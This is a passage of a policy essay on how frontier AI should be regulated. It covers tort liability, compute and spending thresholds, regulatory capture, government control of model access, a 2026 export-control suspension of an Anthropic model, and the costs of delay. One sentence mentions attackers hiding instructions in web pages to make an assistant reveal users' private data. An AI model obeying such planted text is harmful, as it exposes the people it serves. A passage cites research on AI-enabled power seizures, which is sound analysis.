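Even then, a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer, and no insurer could cover it. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil proposes two remedies. Companies would have to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous, so a risky project could not go ahead until an insurer agreed to cover it. Courts could also award punitive damages in smaller cases for the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. To take invented numbers, suppose a company's carelessness caused $10 million of harm and created a one-in-a-thousand risk of a $1 trillion disaster. The court could add $1 billion in punitive damages, the expected cost of the disaster.

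But someone has to estimate the one-in-a-thousand figure, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can estimate such numbers reliably. Compensating people for harm that has already happened doesn't require agreement about risk, but Weil's punitive damages do. He also concedes, in reply to a reader, that his scheme would work badly if small accidents rarely came before large ones. Companies might also learn to prevent the accidents that get them sued without reducing the larger danger.

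In *How Should AI Liability Work*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that American innovation has often depended on limits to liability, as with Covid vaccines and rocket launches, and that tort law has mostly not applied to software. He compares tort claims to a casino in which a lucky few win large sums. In his most ambitious alternative, AI systems would negotiate contracts for each business customer, with generous terms for a florist and stricter ones for a hospital. Participating developers would be immune from tort suits.

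He doesn't think the industry can simply defend the present position, because courts may extend liability whatever legislators do. He therefore also considers a safe harbour, which would protect developers from lawsuits if they followed recognised good practice.

A reader of the essay replied that the hard cases involve people who have no contract with the developer. Ball's contracts could include compensation for bystanders, such as the victims of the virus, but bystanders would have no part in negotiating them. Ball himself says the contracts would not suit an accidental pandemic. He adds that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent such disasters, because managers tend not to think about extreme losses. Leicht writes in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that a developer may not worry about lawsuits if it thinks its next system will change the world.

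Ramakrishnan defends a negligence standard against both of them. He thinks strict liability for misuse would discourage developers from releasing models that do far more good than harm, because the developers would pay for the harm but receive only part of the benefit. But he thinks the threat of lawsuits also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers in their own models. He is not a regulation sceptic, since he concludes that liability needs to be combined with rules that apply before harm occurs.

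American courts have slowly begun to hear such cases. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a boy's suicide. By January 2026 the company and Google had agreed to settle that suit and four related ones, so no jury will decide what reasonable care required in these cases.

### Compute thresholds and how they decay

A compute threshold applies a rule to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, often 10^26. It is attractive because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Supporters of SB 1047 treated it as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball told 80,000 Hours that such thresholds would "age really poorly".

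One reason is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If training efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln *g* years, which is about 2.1 years for a threefold yearly improvement and about 1.3 years for a sixfold one. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would then need 10^25, a tenth of the threshold.

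These rates are uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold improvement each year. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or from about 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year, so the sixfold rate is slightly above their range. Within that range, a tenfold fall takes between 1.4 and 3.9 years. They measured how well models predict ordinary text, and the rate for a particular skill such as virology could be quite different.

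A threshold based on training computation also misses other sources of capability. OpenAI's o1, which changed Ball's mind about the risks, does better when it uses more computation for each answer, which the threshold doesn't count. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below 10^26. Hundreds of small models working together could also fall below the threshold.

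Even counting the computation used to train a model is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether developers should include the computation that generated the training data, or a training run that failed. If a model keeps learning after its release, every use might count as training. Two states could therefore adopt the same computation threshold and still disagree about which models exceed it.

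Critics also complain that a fixed threshold will cover too many models, because computation gets cheaper and ordinary companies will eventually cross it. This complaint and the first can both be right, though they seem opposed, because a single threshold cannot serve two aims. Legislators have to raise it to follow the frontier as the leading companies train larger models, but lower it to catch every model that could help with the virus as training becomes more efficient.

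Legislators could instead write a rule that applies to any model with a dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about how to measure many of these capabilities. A developer would also have a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring its model under the rule.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying frontier AI rules to large developers. They wrote their paper before Ball joined the White House, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published it in July 2025. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on general-purpose models with something like human reasoning counts toward the threshold. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

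The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. Legislators could choose another sum, count only spending on computation, or cover every developer that has trained a model above a compute threshold.

The paper is less definite about what these companies would have to do, partly because its two authors may disagree. They think some disclosure requirement is justified. A developer might have to report regularly on dangerous capabilities it had found and how it had looked for them, and report major decisions in between. Stricter versions could require a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or outside safety audits. The strictest version they describe, without endorsing it, involves licences and constant inspection like those for nuclear power stations.

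They expect this kind of trigger to last longer because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Legislators without a technical background can also follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. And nobody has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, because the duty to report falls on the company.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. It makes sense to approve each drug, because nothing its maker does later makes that drug more dangerous. Regulators supervise the bank itself, because its failure at any time can make a safe financial product risky. An AI developer might have a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither may look alarming on its own, but together they could help an attacker, and a duty on the company can cover both.

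A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies could be at the frontier that the attempt would be obvious.

A small company with a dangerous model is a harder case. Suppose a start-up spends $50 million a year and builds a model that gives expert help with viruses. The sample law would not cover the start-up, and neither would a compute threshold if training took fewer than 10^26 operations. People harmed with the model's help could sue, but the start-up would not have enough money to compensate them.

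An entity-based rule avoids the trouble of counting operations, but dangerous capabilities can still spread to companies it doesn't cover, and this becomes more likely as training gets more efficient. If efficiency triples each year and the price of computation stays the same, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost $100 million in about two years and $10 million in about four.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer" to this. If dangerous models spread widely, they say, governments might consider restricting who can possess them, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. They still want the rule for large developers, because the most advanced systems will bring risks of their own. Requiring large companies to report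 new capabilities could also give the government a year or two to prepare before start-ups can afford to develop them. The government would get no such warning if a small company with specialised biological data developed a capability first.

A company that spends $2 billion a year on a general-purpose assistant would fall under the rule even if the assistant could not help with the virus at all. (The sample law would exclude the company if it spent the money on software that only drives cars.) The cost of including this company depends on the duties that Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open. Regularly reporting that it found nothing alarming would be cheap for a company of that size, but constant inspection would be expensive and mostly pointless.

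Even this assistant could cause harm if hundreds of millions of people relied on it. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in web pages that make it reveal its users' private information. People outside the company cannot know that a model is harmless until somebody checks, so some companies will have to report on models that turn out to be safe.

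## The objection that regulation concentrates power in large firms or the state

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would put duties on only a few very rich companies. Some sceptics suspect these companies would welcome the duties, because rules keep competitors away. Others worry more about government officials, who would gain influence over the most capable models.

Both fears are about concentrated power, but they differ over who is to blame. In the capture argument, companies use the state against their rivals, whereas in the government-monopoly argument, the state uses safety rules to control the companies and, through them, everybody else. Evidence for one can count against the other. For example, if a regulator shuts down a company's best product, that suggests the company hasn't captured the regulator.

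### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in a 1983 article why unlikely allies often support the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it closed their legal competitors one day a week. The two groups didn't have to meet for this to work, because the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban and the bootleggers could give money to those who did.

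Andreessen applied the model to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. The Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from competition by start-ups and open-source projects. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as a precedent. Congress passed it to restrain banks that were too big to fail, but the biggest banks are now larger than they were before the 2008 crisis.

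The banking example is weakened by the fact that the number of American commercial banks had already fallen from about 14,000 to about 7,000 between the mid-1980s and 2008. But Andreessen had good reason to be suspicious, because three weeks before his essay appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most capable models.

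In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for a wave of state bills that he said was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his own fear of AI. Sacks, like Andreessen, came to the debate from venture capital.

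### Who pays for the rules and who lobbies for them

If Sacks is right, AI rules should cost small companies proportionally more than large ones, and large companies should lobby for them.

Compliance takes lawyers, testers and paperwork, and much of this costs about the same whatever the company's size. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million, but only 0.1% for one that takes in $5 billion.

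Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) looked for this effect in Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. *Privacy and Market Concentration* tracked the outside services, such as analytics and advertising tools, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites' use of these services for European visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Overall, the effect faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

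The American laws on frontier AI include size exemptions to avoid this. The heaviest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act to use the same revenue figure. In the invented example, no company with revenue above $500 million would pay more than 1% of it. California also places some lighter duties on smaller developers that pass the compute threshold, such as reporting serious incidents, but a company with enough money for such a training run can probably afford to file a report.

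Amodei pointed to the $500 million exemption in his reply to Sacks. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

Sacks's complaint fits some broader state laws better. Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed, covered companies that merely use AI to make decisions about jobs or loans, and it exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from only some of its duties. But that law deals mainly with discrimination, while Anthropic campaigns mainly about catastrophic risk. Sceptics can also reply that exemptions shrink, because a later legislature may lower the threshold, or a hospital may ask a small supplier for the same documents that the law requires of a large one.

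The companies' lobbying fits the theory less well. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed or criticised SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed a European code or signed a federal agreement. Altman's request for licences was therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI would respond to actual bills. Anthropic is the exception among the large developers, and has since drafted its own bill.

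A narrower version of the capture argument remains plausible. A company that already runs expensive safety tests loses little when the law requires everyone to run them, while less careful rivals have to spend money catching up. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It would explain Anthropic's support for SB 53 even if Anthropic had no plan to drive out start-ups, since the law would mainly disadvantage other large developers. But a company that sincerely wanted its rivals to take more care would also support the law.

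Companies can also use safety measures against competitors without the state's help. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that anti-competitive moves disguised as safety undermine the case for companies to coordinate a slowdown. His example was a set of Anthropic safeguards that degraded the output of its model Claude Fable 5.

### Money in the 2026 elections

In 2026 the two sides spent heavily on congressional elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include Andreessen and, as WYSU (2026) reported, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and received money from Amodei and from Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February.

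According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. These totals depend on which spending they include. The tracker Citation Needed lists only $37.3 million in independent expenditures by Leading the Future's network.

Public First and Leading the Future fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Public First, which wanted more regulation, spent about $15 million to support him, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies had by then put money into 35 elections and got very little in return.

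Both networks became more cautious after the primaries, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, reports that they changed tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the analysis. Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

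When NDTV Profit published its report, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had won and two races were undecided, while ten of Public First's 17 candidates had won. The comparison favours Leading the Future because it backed many candidates in safe seats. After it spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Its donors also spent larger sums elsewhere on losing campaigns. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, count $116 million in contributions from Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, mostly to Republicans, in a year when Democrats won.

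Money may be more useful for stopping laws than for passing them. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A group that wants to block a bill therefore needs only 41 senators on its side.

Anthropic funded one side, and OpenAI's president funded the other with personal money. This is evidence against the claim that large AI companies were jointly buying protection through regulation. Both sides had a commercial interest in the outcome, because investors gain from light rules and a careful developer may gain from strict ones.

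### When self-interest makes a rule worse

Even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, SB 53 could still be a good law, just as Sunday drinking may have done harm no matter who profited from the ban. Likewise, Andreessen's case against licensing isn't wrong just because his firm owns stakes in start-ups.

Yandle's model is more useful for examining the details of a rule. Congress's 1977 changes to air pollution law effectively required new coal power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. But the requirement also protected eastern mines, whose coal was high in sulphur, because power stations could no longer avoid the expense of scrubbers by buying cleaner western coal. A simple limit on emissions would have let power stations choose the cheaper method.

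An AI law would deserve the same suspicion if it required something that only the largest developers could supply and that did little for safety. For example, it might mandate one company's testing method when a cheaper one works as well. A duty to publish a safety plan, with small companies exempt, doesn't closely fit that description. A requirement to get a licence before training models might fit it, depending on who grants the licence and what the applicant has to prove.

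Licensing could also suit officials, since a government would plausibly find a few companies easier to control than hundreds. Andreessen said in December 2024 that members of the Biden administration had told him they expected the AI industry to consist of two or three large companies under close government control. The claim rests on his firm's account of private meetings.

### Ball's fear of a government monopoly

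Ball's argument would hold even if no company wanted the rules. He imagines a government that sees every powerful model before the public does and tests it against secret standards. Outsiders could not tell whether officials had held a model back because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. If officials also helped choose who got early access, developers and customers would both need their goodwill. The government and its approved partners could end up with the best models while everyone else used older ones.

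He told The Cognitive Revolution that this could lead to "very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective", and that he would make the same criticism of any president. 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026) quotes him as fearing a future in which "access to frontier models is gated".

Ball doesn't expect the government to seize the companies outright. He concedes that it could commandeer their computing power under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give national defence priority over other customers. But he thinks the state needs the companies too much to do so. He also argues that if AI spreads widely, every bank and university will have a reason to oppose confiscation. Gated access would weaken that protection, because fewer institutions would have anything to lose.

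The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, shows how a government can put pressure on a developer. Tsiphorah Fried recounts in an essay for the Hudson Institute that in July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company permitted to deploy its models on classified government networks. The two sides then disagreed over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use the models for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous lethal weapons. Early in 2026 the department declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems.

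Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and by June the dispute had reached the federal appeals court in Washington. The department was phasing out its Anthropic contracts by the end of the year, while other agencies kept using the company's models. The National Security Agency (NSA), though part of the department, kept its contract and reportedly respected Anthropic's two limits. Ball said he would have resigned over the designation if he had still been working for the administration.

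A customer is free to stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. The label is more troubling, because it concerns sabotage and the dispute was about contract terms. But the department used its existing powers over suppliers, not an AI safety law, so the absence of AI rules did not protect Anthropic.

### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an order on testing frontier models. According to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), he said on 21 May that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with American lawyers, reports that the final order cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 to meet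 the industry's concerns.

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order tells several agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The section containing these provisions states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

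Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to pass them and attackers might learn from them. But the order requires officials to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not find out why its model crossed the threshold. The same secrecy would hide a mistaken or vindictive decision.

Ball soon argued that the programme was voluntary only in name. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarises his claims that the programme had become an approval regime and that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a model cleared.

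Events later that month gave him some support. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June a developer announced it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had told the government who they were. The developer called this a short-term step. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews of its model unsustainable.

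Companies find such requests hard to ignore, and delay costs them money. In an essay that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Ball says developers have only a few months after a release before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. He adds that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only a hundred companies approved by the government.

Other people close to the administration think the testing covers too little. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, points out that the best models are available only to AI companies' own staff, and calls this a loophole. The gap is real, and Ball worries about internal use too. But to close it, the government would have to find out what models companies are using internally, which goes far beyond an optional check before release and is how a sceptic would expect voluntary review to grow.

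### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under a different law. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the department's letter arrived on 12 June and gave no specific details of the security concern.

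The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The department cited two provisions:

- **15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)**, a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.
- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

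Neither fits the case easily. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. It is also unclear whether answering a user's question counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if someone "releases" the technology. Fable's users see its answers but not its parameters or source code.

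The government could reply that foreign companies copy models by asking them enormous numbers of questions and training on the answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because of how the export rules treat software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the finished program, yet the rules count showing a foreigner the source code as an export, but not showing him the finished program. Mayer Brown adds that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to extend controls to remote access.

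The controls lasted eighteen days. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

The evidence for the order seems thin. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic says that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. These are Anthropic's own tests, and it badly wanted its product back. But it also reports that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

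Ball complained that officials kept changing their explanation until they settled on Anthropic having given access to SK Telecom, a South Korean company. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Both accounts support the worry, also raised in Slaughter and May's interview, that a few officials were making these decisions based on their own views.

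The department also got commitments from Anthropic in return for lifting the controls. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic has promised officials earlier access to its models, staff to help with testing and a large allocation of computing power. Some of these promises may be good policy, but a company that has lost its best product is in a weak position to refuse them.

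Sacks was therefore partly right. Within ten days of an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, an American developer needed a licence to offer its model to foreigners. But the requirement came from a power that Congress had granted the Commerce Department eight years earlier, not from the voluntary programme, and the disclaimer limits only one section of the order. The episode also counts against his accusation of capture, since none of Anthropic's competitors faced anything comparable that month.

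### Would a clear law restrain officials?

Anthropic took the suspension as a reason for legislation. On this view, officials used the closest existing law because none had been written for AI. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the suspension fell short of those principles. After the controls ended, it asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. A statute could name the official who decides, set a deadline, require written reasons and let the company appeal.

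However, the Commerce Department did have a statute that June, and it did not restrain officials. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual form of judicial review for federal agencies. A customer of Anthropic's with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority under the act. The department lifted the controls a week later. A new AI law would limit officials, rather than give them another power, only if it let courts review their decisions quickly and stopped them from using older powers for the same purpose.

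Power can also concentrate without regulation. Anthropic alone decided that the public would get Fable while a few partners got Mythos. An organisation it turned down had no right of appeal, and voters cannot remove its executives. Ball himself has said that a sufficiently valuable OpenAI would be a serious problem.

Sceptics can answer that a dissatisfied customer may go to a competitor, and that a company has no police. The first point depends on how closely competitors' models match the company's own. They matched fairly closely in June 2026 if Anthropic is right that rival models could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. But Anthropic also claims that Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. If so, a customer who needed that ability could not get an equally good model from a competitor.

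Many safety advocates share Ball's fear of secret, exclusive access. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that would-be dictators have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse, but that someone with sole control of sufficiently capable AI could use it to replace them. The paper warns about both heads of state and company executives, and recommends that several independent groups have access to the most powerful systems. One ending of *AI 2027* leaves a small committee in control of superintelligence. Ball's hope that banks and universities will resist confiscation also assumes that power is safer when using it requires many people's cooperation.

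Another reason secret testing should bother safety advocates is that voters who never learn the results cannot judge whether a model is dangerous or whether officials are exaggerating. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the June measures as moving the decision about who may use these models from open politics to national security.

The government-monopoly argument is therefore strongest against rules that let officials decide in private who may release or use a model. It is much weaker against a duty to publish safety information, which lets the public check on both officials and companies without giving officials a veto.

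## The cost of delay and the competition with China

Even a simple disclosure rule takes companies time to meet, and a stricter rule could delay a model for months. Sceptics object that people who could have benefited from AI will suffer or die in the meantime, and that China will use the time to catch up.

### Benefits that arrive late

Andreessen bases his charge of murder on the belief that AI could fix many common causes of death, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire". Delay would also reduce income. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so if AI raised output by 1%, each year of delay would cost more than $1 trillion.

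Economists know this argument from medicine, where officials who approve drugs have a personal reason to be too slow. The victims of a harmful drug will be on the news, but an official who delays a good drug will hear from almost nobody, because the families of people it could have saved rarely know it existed.

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had injured thousands of babies, most of them outside the United States, Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the law passed. He concluded that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. But new drugs also became scarcer in Britain in those years, so the law probably caused only part of the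 fall.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated how strict a drug regulator should be to minimise the combined harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. Regulators usually accept a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial. They estimated that the best figure was about 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but below 2% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. The right amount of caution therefore depends on what happens to patients who wait, as well as on what the drug might do to them.

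Fortune (2023) replied to Andreessen by asking whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. It also asked about the lives that AI could end. The question about medicine is fair, since most frontier AI laws would not apply to a program that reads X-rays. Andreessen could answer that the most capable general-purpose models are the most likely to find new cures.

### A break-even calculation

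About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, a rule that delays this by one year would lead to 6 million more deaths, or about 0.07% of the world's 8.2 billion people. The rule would save as many lives as are lost to the delay, on average, if it cut the risk of human extinction by 0.07 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.93%.

That reduction will seem small to someone who puts the risk at several per cent, but anyone who puts it at one in ten thousand will reject the delay, because even removing the risk completely would not make up for the lives lost during the year. A shorter delay needs a smaller reduction to break even. On the same assumptions, a 30-day delay would lose about 490,000 lives and would have to lower the risk by 0.006 percentage points.

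The calculation counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old. If each prevented death added ten years of life, and extinction would shorten lives by an average of forty years, the break-even figure for a year's delay would fall to about 0.02 percentage points. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would never be born if humanity died out, and anyone who counts them will accept much longer delays.

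It also doesn't show whether a delay would reduce the risk. Developers might use the extra year for safety research. But a less careful developer might take the lead, or chips might improve so much in the meantime that AI makes a dangerous jump when development resumes. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that nobody can measure a change of 0.07 percentage points. Sceptics are right to ask what a delay would achieve, but the number of deaths it might cause is a weak objection to any delay that would clearly make AI safer.

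### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then pausing

Sceptics find unexpected support in the later work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the debate about AI catastrophes. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Waiting is dangerous too, because about 170,000 people die every day.

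He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33%.

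These limits are so high because the alternative is to give up superintelligence for ever. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

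In the model, launching immediately is optimal if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the optimal wait is about three years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 10%. If the risk starts at 5% instead, it is optimal to launch immediately.

One simplification makes the model too impatient. Bostrom sets the death rate before launch at one in 40 each year, which gives the right average lifespan, but fewer than one person in 100 actually dies in a year. The model therefore exaggerates how many people a short delay would kill. With the actual rate of about 0.75%, the first example gives a wait of more than eight years and a launch risk of about 3%. (The best wait would be somewhat shorter than that, because the death rate would rise as the people now alive grew older.)

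Bostrom also thinks a pause would be most useful once developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because he expects safety research to progress fastest when they can study that system directly. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and being ready to pause for months, or perhaps a few years, before full deployment. Safety tests help in his models because people can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. A sceptic who cites him against early restrictions should also accept serious testing, and probably some delay, before full deployment.

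*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who are alive now. In the forum version, Bostrom stresses that other important factors would affect an overall judgement, including the risk to humanity's long-term future. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should generally want an earlier AI launch because they have less time to wait. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Even if he and Bostrom both counted only living people, they could still disagree about how dangerous a launch would be.

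### What earlier rules cost

The GDPR, Europe's privacy law, offers some evidence about how regulation affects new software. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear, and that launches of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They also modelled the market with and without the law, and estimated that it reduced both app use and the benefit to users by about a third in the long run.

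The estimated loss is large because nobody can tell in advance which new apps people will like. If the law had stopped only apps that were going to fail, users would have lost very little. But the study did not put a value on better privacy. It also had no clean comparison group, because the law affected almost the whole store at once, so other changes to the store may explain part of the fall.

The comparison with frontier AI laws is loose, because a law like California's SB 53 doesn't cover a hobbyist with a free torch app, who did have to comply with the GDPR. The study is more useful for predicting the effect of laws that cover thousands of small companies, such as the rules for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting those rules would cost a supplier €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.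 The total is between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

The cost of frontier laws is harder to estimate because they cover few companies, and those companies already run many safety tests. As an invented example, suppose a developer hires 50 people at $500,000 each to meet its new duties. That would cost $25 million a year, or 2.5% of the $1 billion research budget that Ball and Ramakrishnan use as their threshold. Differing state laws could raise that cost. But if the company expects a new model to earn $1 billion in its first year, a month's delay could cost it about $80 million. Sceptics who worry about cost therefore have more reason to examine waiting periods than paperwork.

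In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and lending, from August of that year to December 2027. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were not ready. The delay supports the sceptics' complaint that legislators set rules before anyone knows what those rules require, and companies that prepared on time may have spent money too early. But it weakens their claim about path dependence, because the EU changed course before the duties took effect.

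### Would China slow down too?

In September 2026 President Trump dismissed new safety warnings and said "Whoever wins AI wins" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). Many sceptics expand on this argument, saying that China would not match an American slowdown, that the American lead is small, and that losing it would be worse than the risks of moving fast.

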